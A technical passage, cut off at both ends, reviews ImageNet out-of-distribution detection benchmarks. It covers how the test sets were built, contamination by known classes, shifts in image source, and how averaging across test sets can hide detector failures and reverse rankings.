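Huang and Li built their four sets by going through lists of categories. From iNaturalist, a collection of 859,000 photographs of more than 5,000 plant and animal species, they picked 110 plants that are not in ImageNet-1K. They also picked 50 categories related to nature, such as forest and iceberg, from SUN, a database of scenes in 397 categories, and another 50 from Places365, a similar database. They sampled images from these categories at random. For the fourth set, they used all of Textures, whose images show objects and surfaces with one of 47 patterns, such as striped or bubbly. They wrote that they had curated the sets carefully to avoid any overlap with the concepts in ImageNet-1K.

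Other test sets take their OOD images from the full ImageNet collection, which has about 21,000 categories. ImageNet-1K is a small part of it. Each category is a node in WordNet, a lexical database that arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific. The categories outside ImageNet-1K are an attractive source of OOD images because their images were collected in the same way as the ID images.

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) built ImageNet-O from the leftover categories, keeping only images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to an ImageNet-1K class. The set is therefore hard by design, especially for detectors that rely on confidence. When *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested MSP on a different ResNet-type network, MSP failed to flag 96.85% of ImageNet-O images, slightly more than random scores would have missed.

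The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) also uses leftover categories. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) built it in *Open-Set Recognition* to test whether a model notices a new kind of object, as opposed to a change in low-level image properties. For each candidate category, they counted the steps in the WordNet tree to each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and added them up. Categories with small totals went into SSB-hard and those with large totals into SSB-easy, with 1,000 categories and 50,000 images in each. A weakness of this method is that a category right next to one ImageNet class can still have a large total if it is far from the other 999.

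Wang and colleagues objected to choosing images by category, so they built OpenImage-O one image at a time. They started with 125,436 Flickr photographs that had been collected without a list of class names. For each photograph, labellers saw the ten ImageNet classes that a classifier ranked highest, with a similar-looking example of each, and decided whether the photograph belonged to any of them. At least two labellers judged each photograph independently, and the final set contains the 17,632 that they agreed were OOD. The set could still contain ImageNet objects that the classifier missed, because their classes might not have been among the ten shown.

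They also warned that a narrow set is easy to "hack", meaning that a detector can do well on it by exploiting a single peculiarity. As evidence, they compared the best AUROC on each set with the average, using nine detectors on one network. The gap was 5.61 points on OpenImage-O, 6.06 on the iNaturalist plants, 10.52 on Textures and 14.39 on ImageNet-O. The gap on Textures fits the argument, but ImageNet-O covers many kinds of object, so its gap more likely arises because its builders chose images to defeat detectors that rely on confidence.

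### Near and far

OpenOOD v1.5 sorts its ImageNet test sets into near-OOD and far-OOD groups. The near-OOD group consists of SSB-hard, in a version with 49,000 images from 980 categories, and NINCO, a hand-checked set described below. The far-OOD group consists of the iNaturalist plants, Textures and OpenImage-O. SUN and Places are not in the suite.

Zhang and colleagues put the sets that detectors found hardest in the near-OOD group. They explain that distance in meaning is hard to define when ImageNet has 1,000 diverse classes. The survey of CLIP-like detectors by Li and colleagues describes a division by semantic similarity instead, which puts the iNaturalist plants and OpenImage-O in near-OOD and leaves Textures in far-OOD. Two papers can therefore report a "near-OOD" average over quite different images.

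Sorting test sets by difficulty is also somewhat circular. A set can be hard because its images resemble the training classes. It can also be hard because many of its images actually show those classes, as in SSB-hard, so a good detector should accept them.

### How many of the images show known classes?

In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random images from each of the common test sets except SUN. They counted an image as in-distribution (ID) if it showed an object from a known class, even in the background, and left out unclear cases. They found that 59.5% of Places was ID, along with 25.6% of Textures and only 2.5% of the iNaturalist plants. With samples of this size, a figure near 50% is accurate to within about five points. Wang and colleagues had already judged a large portion of both SUN and Places to be indistinguishable from ID images.

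The figure for another set, Species, was 57.0%. It contains 1,316 species from iNaturalist, chosen because they were absent even from the full ImageNet. But its largest group is fungi, and ImageNet-1K has a class for mushrooms.

Bitterwolf and colleagues use the term "categorical contamination" for test categories that overlap with a known class. Places, for example, includes hayfields and cornfields, while ImageNet-1K has classes for hay and corn. Reading the category names can reveal these cases, but incidental contamination is visible only in the images. A photograph from the category "table knife" may also show a plate, and many of the "striped" images in Textures show zebras. Wang and colleagues removed four overlapping categories from Textures, including "honeycombed", but Bitterwolf and colleagues still found that about 20% of the remaining images were in-distribution.

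SSB-easy was more contaminated than SSB-hard, at 53.4% against 41.6%. Even if "easy" means far from ImageNet, a large total distance doesn't rule out a close match with a single class.

Researchers have been slow to change their practice. The 2025 survey by Li and colleagues still described the four sets of Huang and Li as rigorously filtered, with no samples from ID classes. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested on ImageNet-O and described its categories as disjoint from ImageNet's, although 20.2% of ImageNet-O was ID in the audit.

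### What contamination does to the error

Contamination penalises good detectors more than bad ones. In an example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a flying fox is photographed in front of some oranges. ImageNet-1K has a class for oranges but not for flying foxes. A vision transformer (ViT), a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, recognised the oranges with enough confidence for MSP to accept the image, which the benchmark counts as a false positive. A weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so MSP rejected the image, which the benchmark counts as correct.

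The size of the effect follows from a short formula. Let $c$ be the share of a test set that shows known classes, and $a$ the share of those images that the detector accepts:

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{measured}} = (1-c)\,\text{FPR}_{\text{true}} + c\,a$$

An ideal detector accepts no OOD images. If it accepts the ID images in the test set as often as it accepts ImageNet validation images, then $a$ is 95%. On Places its measured FPR95 would be $0.595 \times 0.95$, or about 56%.

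Contamination can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one detector accepts 20% of the OOD images in Places and 90% of the images there with known classes, which gives a measured FPR95 of about 62%. A second detector accepts 50% of the OOD images and 60% of the images with known classes, which gives about 56%. The second detector gets the better (lower) score even though it is worse at both rejecting OOD images and accepting images with known classes.

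Subtracting the true rate from both sides of the formula gives the penalty:

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{measured}} - \text{FPR}_{\text{true}} = c\,(a - \text{FPR}_{\text{true}})$$

The term in brackets measures how well the detector separates known from unknown images within the test set, so the penalty is larger for better detectors. Bitterwolf and colleagues saw this when they removed the ID images from their samples and retested a ViT. On Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with Mahalanobis. Dividing these reductions by the contamination rate of 57.0% shows that MSP had accepted images with known classes about 45 points more often than the truly unknown ones, and Mahalanobis about 58 points more often. On Places, FPR95 fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively.

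More recent results suggest another problem. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, ran 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large pretrained transformer, and reported the lowest FPR95 that any of them reached on each set. The table puts their results beside the figure for an ideal detector, which is 95% of the contamination rate. (COOD, ImageNet-1K-OOD and 360OpenSet are further sets made from leftover ImageNet categories.)

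| Test set | Images showing known classes (%) | FPR95 of an ideal detector (%) | Lowest measured FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 | 56.5 | 25.3 |
| Species | 57.0 | 54.2 | 40.2 |
| SSB-easy | 53.4 | 50.7 | 30.0 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 | 39.5 | 33.1 |
| COOD | 38.2 | 36.3 | 13.8 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1 | 30.5 | 48.2 |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9 | 25.6 | 11.9 |
| Textures | 25.6 | 24.3 | 21.2 |
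| ImageNet-O | 20.2 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

On nine of the eleven sets, a real detector scored better than an ideal one would. Some of these differences are within the audit's sampling error, but the one on Places is far too large. An FPR95 of 25.3% means that the detector accepted at most 43% of the Places images with known classes ($25.3/59.5$), even if it accepted no OOD images, so it rejected more than half of the images it should have accepted. The known object in such an image is often small or off to one side, so its class may get a low score. A low FPR95 on Places is therefore partly a result of mistakes, and a researcher who picks the detector with the lowest FPR95 may be picking the one that wrongly rejects the most images with known classes.

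### Sets that people checked by hand

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They took 35 of the classes from Species, 7 from a collection of food photographs, and most of the others from existing datasets or photo websites.

Bitterwolf and colleagues first had to decide what counts as a known class. ImageNet defines each class by one or more keywords, and the images in a class may fit only some of them, so they excluded anything that fits any keyword of any class. This rules out the Sumatran orangutan, for example, because the ImageNet class lists plain "orangutan" as well as the scientific name of the Bornean species. They kept the northern elephant seal because it is not a sea lion. They then inspected every image themselves and removed any that partly showed, or might show, an object from a known class. During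 the inspection, the screen displayed a ViT's top five predictions to remind them of the 1,000 classes.

Bitterwolf and colleagues chose NINCO's classes for variety and difficulty, and they say that a random sample of the unknown is impossible. NINCO is therefore a demanding test, but it doesn't measure how often a deployed detector will fail. They also cleaned samples they had drawn from eleven older sets, which yielded another 2,715 OOD images.

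The NINCO paper also provides 17 kinds of synthetic image that any detector should reject, such as plain black frames. It suggests counting how many kinds a detector fails, where failing means accepting more than 10% of the images of that kind, and leaving these results out of any average. A broken camera can easily produce a black frame, yet on a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, trained only on ImageNet-1K, both ViM and Mahalanobis accepted every black, white and grey image.

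ImageNet-OOD is a larger hand-checked set, with 31,807 images from 637 classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, started from the full ImageNet and removed the 1,000 known classes and everything above or below them in the WordNet tree. They removed "frozen dessert", for instance, because it includes ice cream. They also removed every kind of organism, because WordNet mixes scientific and everyday categories there. WordNet does not place cattle under "herbivore", for example, so checking the tree alone would miss that overlap.

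Next they removed categories too close in meaning to the known ones. In their example, a classifier for dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles, so a cat is arguably a familiar input. Finally, they spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones. This ruled out violas, which look too much like violins, and aqualungs, because nearly every photograph of one shows a scuba diver. They spent another 6 hours removing mislabelled images.

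NINCO and ImageNet-OOD complement each other because more than half of NINCO's classes are species, while ImageNet-OOD has no categories of living things.

### Unknown objects inside ImageNet

Rozumnyi and colleagues looked for OOD images in the ImageNet validation set. An earlier project, ReImageNet, had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a label from the 1,000 classes. Its annotators marked 474 of those as "no ImageNet-1k class" and the rest as uncertain.

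For each of these images, Rozumnyi and colleagues gave two annotators the original label, lists of similar or easily confused classes, the results of a reverse image search and a description by a language model that can read images. The two worked independently, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. An image entered Fi-ImageNet-1k only if the annotators could name the object and agreed that no known class was visible. One such image shows a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

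The annotators accepted 655 images as OOD, showing 522 different things. Of the rest, 962 showed a known class and 980 remained ambiguous. Even among the 474 images that ReImageNet had placed outside ImageNet, the annotators confirmed only 205 as OOD and found a known class in 197. People evidently find it hard to tell whether an image falls outside all 1,000 classes, even with a lot of help.

The set is very difficult. The lowest FPR95 with EVA02-L was 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD. The small number of images adds an uncertainty of less than 4 points, far too little to explain the difference. The way the images were selected explains much of it. All 655 had once passed a human check as examples of a known class, and 358 show a close relative of that class, such as another breed or a similar instrument. A high error on such images is weak evidence of how a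 detector will handle an unfamiliar object that nobody would confuse with a known one.

Benchmarks use the validation set as ID data, but the 655 images, about 1.3% of the set, are really OOD. This matters much less than the contamination of the OOD sets. A perfect detector would reject those images, which would use up 1.3 of the 5 percentage points of rejections that the protocol allows and slightly lower the detector's threshold.

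### Known classes that look unfamiliar

OpenOOD's "full-spectrum" test adds altered images of known classes to the ID set, and a detector should accept them. The images come from three sets. Zhang and colleagues sample 10,000 from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. They use all of ImageNet-R, which has paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 classes, and all of ImageNet-V2, a new collection of photographs.

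Between the standard and full-spectrum settings, MSP on ResNet-50 lost about 15 points of AUROC on near-OOD and fell from 85.23% to 72.32% on far-OOD. GradNorm fell from 72.96% to 62.70% on near-OOD and from 90.25% to 83.49% on far-OOD. MOS had the smallest near-OOD drop, from 72.85% to 66.17%. Its near-OOD score was lower than MSP's in the standard setting but more than five points higher in the full-spectrum setting.

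Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tried a stricter version in which all the ID images were altered. With sketches of known classes as ID and ImageNet-OOD as OOD, the mean AUROC over 13 convolutional networks was 46.4% for MSP, 39.9% for the energy score and 31.8% for ViM. Values below 50% mean that a sketch of a known object usually scored lower than a photograph of an unknown one. ViM was therefore more sensitive to the change from photographs to drawings than to the change from known to unknown objects.

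### Do detectors respond to content or to the image source?

That sensitivity raises a doubt about the ordinary benchmark, because photographs from iNaturalist or Flickr may differ from ImageNet's in framing, resolution or processing as well as in what they show. A detector could then do well by responding to the source of an image rather than to the new object in it. Covariate shift is a change in appearance that leaves the classes the same, and semantic shift is the arrival of new classes.

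Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky designed ImageNet-OOD to keep covariate shift small. The table gives mean AUROC, in percent, over their 13 networks, with ordinary ImageNet validation images as the in-distribution data.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 |
| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 |

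ASH beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but is slightly worse than MSP on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the newer detectors in the table improves on MSP by as much as one point. The maximum logit's small gain there comes from giving higher ranks to ID images that the network misclassifies. It ranks the OOD images almost exactly as MSP does.

The table alone can't settle the matter, because the two sets also differ in content. Three further experiments bear on the source more directly. In one, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky grouped the images in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD by their distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K image, using the features of a network that had not been trained on ImageNet. At equal distances, energy, ViM and ReAct reacted more strongly to restyled images of known classes than to new classes. In another, which used only one image, they zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich.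 The classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence, but its ViM score fell from above 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images to above only 61.6% of them.

The last experiment used ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned no classes, so a detector that uses it can't tell known from unknown and should perform at chance. The detectors did perform at chance on ImageNet-OOD, but they flagged strongly blurred ImageNet images as OOD and tended to score noisy ones as more ID than the originals. The scores can therefore depend on simple image statistics even when the network has learned nothing. It remains unclear how much this contributes to the results of trained networks.

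Zhang and colleagues shared this concern and say they kept covariate shift low in their near-OOD group by including a set from the same source as the ID images. ASH still beat MSP by about two points on that group, so the advantage of newer detectors may not depend entirely on the source. But NINCO, the other half of the group, comes mostly from elsewhere. Rozumnyi and colleagues argue that both NINCO and ImageNet-OOD may still contain differences that a detector can exploit, because neither draws its OOD images from the ImageNet-1K validation set. They offer no test that separates the effect of these differences from that of their own images' closer resemblance to known classes. Their objection is stronger against NINCO than against ImageNet-OOD, because ImageNet-OOD's images share ImageNet's collection process.

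### Do detectors measure the wrong thing?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more radical criticism. They argue that the usual detectors measure the wrong things, which cleaner test sets can't fix. Mahalanobis measures whether an image's features are far from those of the training images, and MSP measures whether the network is unsure which known label to give. An image of a new class need not have unusual features or make the network unsure. A network trained to separate cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes dogs from both, and may confidently classify a dog as a truck. In a small demonstration, they trained a network on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and used dogs as OOD images. Mahalanobis reached an AUROC of 53.7%, hardly better than chance.

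On ImageNet, they estimated how much of the error comes from the features themselves. They trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ID images from those of OOD images, which a real detector cannot do, and treated the remaining error as irreducible. On ImageNet-OOD, this error was more than 5% of AUROC even for DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. They also showed that Mahalanobis improves by more than ten points on average if someone picks the most useful feature directions for each OOD set. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and on the iNaturalist images, so choosing them requires knowing what the unknown images will look like.

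Detectors that use the output layer have trouble because a network can also be uncertain about ID images. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, which can make the network uncertain between labels. When Li, Lu and colleagues used only such photographs as ID, these detectors separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. "Irreducible" is too strong a word, because a linear classifier does not set a limit for detectors with curved boundaries, such as Mahalanobis and KNN. Li, Lu and colleagues also report that detectors perform at chance on the "striped" images of Textures, which they present as OOD images with low uncertainty. Many of those images show zebras, an ImageNet class, so a network is right to label them confidently as zebras.

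They anticipate several replies. One is to combine features and logits, as ViM does, but in their tests such hybrids did not consistently beat MSP or Mahalanobis. Another is to include some OOD images in training and train the network to give uncertain predictions for them. With a CIFAR-10 network, this improved detection on most test sets with new classes, but accuracy on altered images of known classes fell by more than ten points. A third is to add an explicit "unknown" class, which worked only for test images similar to that class's training examples. A network trained with cups and skyscrapers as its unknown class classified bottles and cans as unknown, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to its known class of porcupines.

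The most persuasive reply is that a detector can be useful without measuring exactly the right thing, as long as new classes usually produce unusual features or uncertain outputs. The best detector on EVA02-L wrongly accepted only 12.2% of the 2,715 cleaned images from older sets. Li, Lu and colleagues themselves accept that extensive pretraining over many classes generally helps, although they found that detection on ImageNet-OOD improved very slowly as networks grew.

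Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight CLIP-type networks, which can compare a picture with any list of names, on Fi-ImageNet-1k. With only the 1,000 known class names to compare against, the best detector on each network had an average FPR95 of 77.8%. Adding names of similar things outside ImageNet, which a language model had generated for each class, reduced the average to 58.6%. Adding the correct names of the 522 unknown things instead reduced it to 13.8%. No deployed detector could have that list, so the last figure is only a bound. But it shows that these networks can tell the unknown objects from the known ones when they have the right names to compare. This supports the view of Li, Lu and colleagues that detectors need information from outside the training classes, and it counts against the idea that the images are too similar to separate.

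## What does an average over test sets hide?

Two detectors can have the same average even though they fail on quite different images. Suppose that two new detectors, again called A and B, run on the same backbone and have these FPR95 values on the four sets of Huang and Li:

| | Plants | SUN | Places | Textures | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 5% | 45% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Detector B | 28% | 30% | 32% | 30% | 30% |

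Mean detection error depends only on mean FPR95, so it is also the same for both, at 17.5%. Yet an operator whose unfamiliar images are mostly plants should choose A, which wrongly accepts 5% of plant images, while B accepts 28%. For a drone that photographs landscapes, B is much better. An operator who can't predict what kinds of unfamiliar images will appear might also prefer B, because its FPR95 never exceeds 32% on these sets.

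Let $w_i$ be the share of an operator's OOD images that resemble test set $i$. The share of all OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts is then

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{overall}} = \sum_i w_i \,\text{FPR}_i$$

The equal-weight average assumes that every $w_i$ is one quarter. If half of the OOD images resemble the plants and the rest are split equally among the other three sets, the overall rate is 21.7% for A and 29.3% for B. If half resemble Places instead, the rate is 36.7% for A and 30.7% for B. Equal weights are a convention, used because nobody knows the real shares in advance.

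### Sixteen pairs of datasets

Tajwar and colleagues did an early study of this problem on small images. They paired three ID datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (a set of house numbers), with seven OOD sets, which gave 16 usable pairs. All detectors ran on a ResNet-34, and none had access to OOD images. ODIN used a fixed temperature of 1,000 and left the pixels unchanged.

They also tested their own detector, Pairwise OOD detection (POD), which stores 20 training images per class. For a new image, POD computes the average squared distance between its features and those of each class's stored images. It uses the smallest of these averages to measure how unfamiliar the image is.

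The table gives the number of pairs, out of 16, on which the detector in the row had a higher AUROC than the detector in the column. The first number is for networks trained on all the training data and the second for networks trained on 10% of it.

| | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | POD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | – | 2 / 3 | 2 / 9 | 3 / 3 |
| ODIN | 14 / 13 | – | 4 / 13 | 4 / 13 |
| Mahalanobis | 14 / 7 | 12 / 3 | – | 12 / 6 |
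| POD | 13 / 13 | 12 / 3 | 4 / 10 | – |

No detector beat another on all 16 pairs. With the full training data, Mahalanobis won most of its comparisons against each of the other three detectors. With 10% of the data, it lost most of its comparisons against each of them, even MSP, and ODIN performed best.

Tajwar and colleagues attribute Mahalanobis's decline to its covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate. That can't be the whole explanation, because POD has no covariance matrix and its record against ODIN fell just as far, from 12 wins to 3. Features learned from little data are probably worse for measuring distances in general.

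Counting wins ignores their size, so a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of 20 points. Still, a detector that wins on 14 of 16 pairs is a sensible default for similar data. But it would have been the wrong choice with a smaller training set, and averaging over more OOD sets would not have revealed that.

### Why confidence and distance trade places

Tajwar and colleagues built two toy datasets of points in a plane to show that such reversals don't depend on implementation details. Each dataset has two ID classes that a straight line can separate. They compared two detectors, one using MSP on a linear classifier and the other using the distance to the nearest training point. Both approaches classify the ID test points perfectly.

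In the first dataset, the OOD points lie far from both the training points and the line between the classes. A linear classifier becomes more confident the further a point is from that line, even where there was no training data. MSP therefore scores every OOD point above every ID point and gets an AUROC of 0%, while the distance detector gets 100%.

In the second, the ID points are widely scattered and the OOD points lie close to the line. The classifier has low confidence on the OOD points, so MSP reaches an AUROC of 100%. The distance detector reaches only 32.5%, because a few stray training points lie next to the OOD points and make them look in-distribution.

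In a simpler, one-dimensional version, let $x$ be the position relative to a boundary at zero, and let the top probability be $1/(1+e^{-|x|})$. If all ID points lie between 1 and 3 on either side, their top probability is at most 0.953. An OOD point at 10 gets 0.99995, although it is at least 7 units from any training point. Now put training points at 1, 4, 7 and 10 on each side. An ID test point at 2.5 is 1.5 units from its nearest training point and has a top probability of 0.92. An OOD point at 0.5 is only 0.5 units from a training point and has a top probability of 0.62, so distance ranks the two points in the wrong order and top probability ranks them correctly.

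The same reasoning applies to any two detectors with fixed thresholds. If each rejects some OOD images that the other accepts, either can win, depending on which of those images the test set contains. One detector can win on every possible OOD set only if it rejects every OOD image that the other rejects, and others as well. Confidence and distance measure such different things that a detector based on one is unlikely to meet this condition against a detector based on the other.

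This doesn't show how often the ranking will change in practice, because someone could choose those test sets specifically to reverse it. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is too broad a problem for any one method to be best, and recommend looking for narrower settings in which detectors behave consistently.

### How much results vary on ImageNet

When Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on EVA02-L, the lowest FPR95 that any detector reached on a test set ranged from 1.2% on the iNaturalist plants to 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Seven detectors had the lowest FPR95 on at least one of the 14 separate sets: Mahalanobis++ on six, ViM and NECO on two each, and ReAct, NNGuide, NAC and plain Mahalanobis on one each. NECO and NAC are newer detectors that read features, and NNGuide combines features with logits. By AUROC, five detectors ranked first on at least one set.

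No single detector achieved all of those best values. To reach them, an operator would have to switch detectors depending on the kind of unfamiliar image, which the operator can't know beforehand.

Some of the wins mean little because many detectors score about the same. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, for example, 13 of the 21 detectors had an FPR95 between 65.0% and 68.2%. Contamination doesn't explain why the winner changes from one test set to another, since six detectors still shared the wins on the cleaned samples from the eleven older sets. On seven of these sets, the cleaned sample had a different winner from the full set, but each sample had only 151 to 383 images, so some of those differences are probably noise.

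FPR95 depends much more on the choice of test set than on the choice of images within it. When Rozumnyi and colleagues repeatedly drew 655 images from each of the larger sets, FPR95 typically varied by less than 2 points from draw to draw. Across the sets, the spread was 12.7 to 16.4 points, depending on the backbone.

A reasonable average can combine a very good result with a poor one. For OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues ran 19 post-hoc detectors on an ImageNet-1K ResNet-50. ViM had the third-best AUROC on the far-OOD group, at 92.68%, but only the fourteenth-best on the near-OOD group, at 72.08%. MSP was about four points better than ViM on the near group and more than seven points worse on the far group. The paper reports the two groups separately, so readers can see this, but a single mean over all five test sets would put ViM about three points ahead of MSP.

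### Failures inside a single test set

Even the result for one test set is an average. NINCO is useful here because Bitterwolf and colleagues calculated FPR95 for each of its 64 classes before taking the mean.

The best combination tested was Mahalanobis on a ViT pretrained on the full ImageNet, with a mean of 27.5%. The same detector accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often took for sea lions, and 91% of the cat-faced spiders, which resemble the barn spiders in ImageNet-1K. Most people would also find these animals hard to tell apart, but the detector also accepted 84% of the doughnuts, which the classifier confused with bagels, and 73% of the chicken quesadillas, which it confused with burritos.

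The fur seals contribute about 1.5 points to the mean (98/64), so detecting every one of them would improve a detector's average by no more than that. Detecting them should be possible, because a ViT trained to classify the full ImageNet, which has a category for fur seals, labelled 92% of these photographs correctly.

Plotting the results for all 64 classes also shows which classes an improvement comes from. On a pretrained ViT, the maximum logit had a mean FPR95 more than ten points lower than MSP's. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that most of this improvement came from classes that were already fairly easy, and on the hardest classes the maximum logit did no better than MSP. Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis and ViM improved on MSP for both easy and hard classes.

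The failures on the synthetic unit tests are more surprising. ViM on a pretrained ViT had a mean FPR95 on NINCO about 20 points lower than MSP's, but it accepted every plain white image and 46% of the grey ones, while MSP accepted none of them. On a ConvNeXt pretrained on the full ImageNet, ViM accepted only 0.5% of the images in a test of various single colours, but all the plain black, white and grey images. Even an average over single-coloured images can therefore hide a failure on black images, which a camera produces when its lens is covered.

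ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed more than one of the 17 unit tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. These failures would barely have shown in the mean even if it had included the unit tests. For example, if a detector accepts an average of 30% of the images over 64 classes and then accepts every image in a sixty-fifth, its average rises to only about 31%.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

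In an equal-weight average, a test set affects the ranking only if detectors differ on it. The strongest systems now differ little on the iNaturalist plants. For seven of the eight backbones tested by Rozumnyi and colleagues, the lowest FPR95 was between 0.8% and 1.7% on the plants, while on Places it was between 17.8% and 41.8%. Cutting FPR95 on the plants from 1.7% to 0.8% removes about half of the errors on that set, but lowers a four-set mean by only about 0.2 percentage points.

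Whether a test set is nearly solved depends on the backbone. On the eighth backbone, a ResNet-50, the best detector still accepted 31.4% of the plant images. Most studies still use a ResNet-50, so the plant images can affect their rankings considerably.

A set can also have little influence because every detector does badly on it. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) report per-set figures for OpenOOD v1.5 in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They compare their detector, FOLD, with 13 existing ones, whose results they take from Zhang and colleagues. FOLD measures how sharply the energy score curves when the penultimate features change slightly, and this curvature tends to be greater for OOD images. FOLD-A combines FOLD with ASH, and AutoFOLD-A also sets the method's one adjustable constant without using OOD images. The table gives FPR95, in percent, for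 some of these detectors on the same ResNet-50.

| Detector | SSB-hard | NINCO | Plants | Textures | OpenImage-O | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoFOLD-A | 76.44 | 50.46 | 15.15 | 14.20 | 27.78 | 36.81 |
| ASH | 73.66 | 52.97 | 14.04 | 15.26 | 29.15 | 37.02 |
| FOLD-A | 76.66 | 48.78 | 14.67 | 16.97 | 28.07 | 37.03 |
| ReAct | 77.55 | 55.82 | 16.72 | 29.64 | 32.58 | 42.46 |
| ViM | 80.41 | 62.29 | 30.68 | 10.51 | 32.82 | 43.34 |
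| KNN | 83.36 | 58.39 | 40.80 | 17.31 | 44.27 | 48.83 |
| MSP | 74.49 | 56.88 | 43.34 | 60.87 | 50.13 | 57.14 |

On SSB-hard, 12 of the 13 existing detectors had an FPR95 between 73.66% and 83.36%, and the other, Mahalanobis, had 92.10%. On Textures, the 13 ranged from 10.51% to 60.87%. Each set counts for one fifth of the mean, but Textures has several times as much influence on the ranking.

Similar test sets distort the average in a different way. In Huang and Li's suite, SUN and Places together give scenes half of the average, while plants and textures get a quarter each. Detectors A and B, from the start of this section, tie only because of this double weight on scenes. Averaging the two scene sets into one result first changes the mean to 24.2% for A and 29.7% for B. In Huang and Li's test on real data, MSP accepted almost the same share of images from both scene sets, so the second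 set added little information about MSP. Half of the average also comes from sets with serious contamination.

OpenOOD v1.5, which has no scene sets, leans towards living things instead, through the plants and the many species in NINCO.

### Can one test set decide the winner?

Suppose one detector leads another by $D$ points in a mean over $n$ sets, and let $d_k$ be its lead on set $k$ alone. Without that set, the mean lead becomes

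$$D_{\text{without } k} = \frac{nD - d_k}{n-1}$$

If one method leads another by an average of $D$ points over $n$ test sets, its leads on the individual sets sum to $nD$. Removing a set reverses the order if the method's lead on that set is greater than $nD$, and adding a set reverses it if the method trails by more than $nD$ points on the new set.

With five sets, even a large lead in the mean can depend on one of them. KNN beats MSP by 8.3 points in the mean, so removing one set would reverse the ranking only if KNN's lead on that set exceeded 41.6 points. On Textures, it leads by 43.6. Without Textures, MSP is slightly ahead, at 56.21% compared with 56.71%. The reversal is clearer by AUROC, where KNN leads by one point with Textures and trails by 2.4 without it. A researcher who reads only the mean could conclude that KNN is generally better than MSP on this network, although the evidence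 for that comes mostly from its performance on Textures.

The gaps are much smaller at the top of the ranking, and the winner changes more easily. The next table gives the mean FPR95 of the three leading detectors when one test set is left out.

| Set left out | ASH | FOLD-A | AutoFOLD-A | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.02 | 37.03 | 36.81 | AutoFOLD-A |
| SSB-hard | 27.86 | 27.12 | 26.90 | AutoFOLD-A |
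| NINCO | 33.03 | 34.09 | 33.39 | ASH |
| Plants | 42.76 | 42.62 | 42.22 | AutoFOLD-A |
| Textures | 42.46 | 42.05 | 42.46 | FOLD-A |
| OpenImage-O | 38.98 | 39.27 | 39.06 | ASH |

Any of the three can come first. AutoFOLD-A leads ASH by only 0.21 points over the five sets, which is too little to matter, and ASH has the higher mean AUROC, at 88.71% compared with 87.60%.

ASH's lead over the other existing detectors is much more secure. On average, it is 5.4 points ahead of ReAct, the next best of the 13, and it beats ReAct on every set. ASH also remains first among the 13 whichever set is left out, so the average is consistent with the individual results here.

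Replacing the whole suite can have a larger effect than dropping one set. When Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a pretrained ViT on the older, contaminated sets, ViM had the lowest mean FPR95 and relative Mahalanobis ranked sixth. On NINCO, Mahalanobis ranked first and relative Mahalanobis second. The best backbone for MSP also changed, from ViTs with CLIP pretraining to a ConvNeXt.

Averaging across benchmarks with different ID data hides even more. Park and colleagues report that FOLD-R, their method combined with ReAct, improves on the best earlier averages across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K by 1.63 points of AUROC and 2.30 points of FPR95. But on ImageNet-1K alone, FOLD-R had a mean FPR95 of 40.36%, worse than ASH's 37.02%. ASH has a poor overall average mainly because its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 81.61%, which is irrelevant to someone choosing a detector for an ImageNet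 classifier.

### The case for averaging

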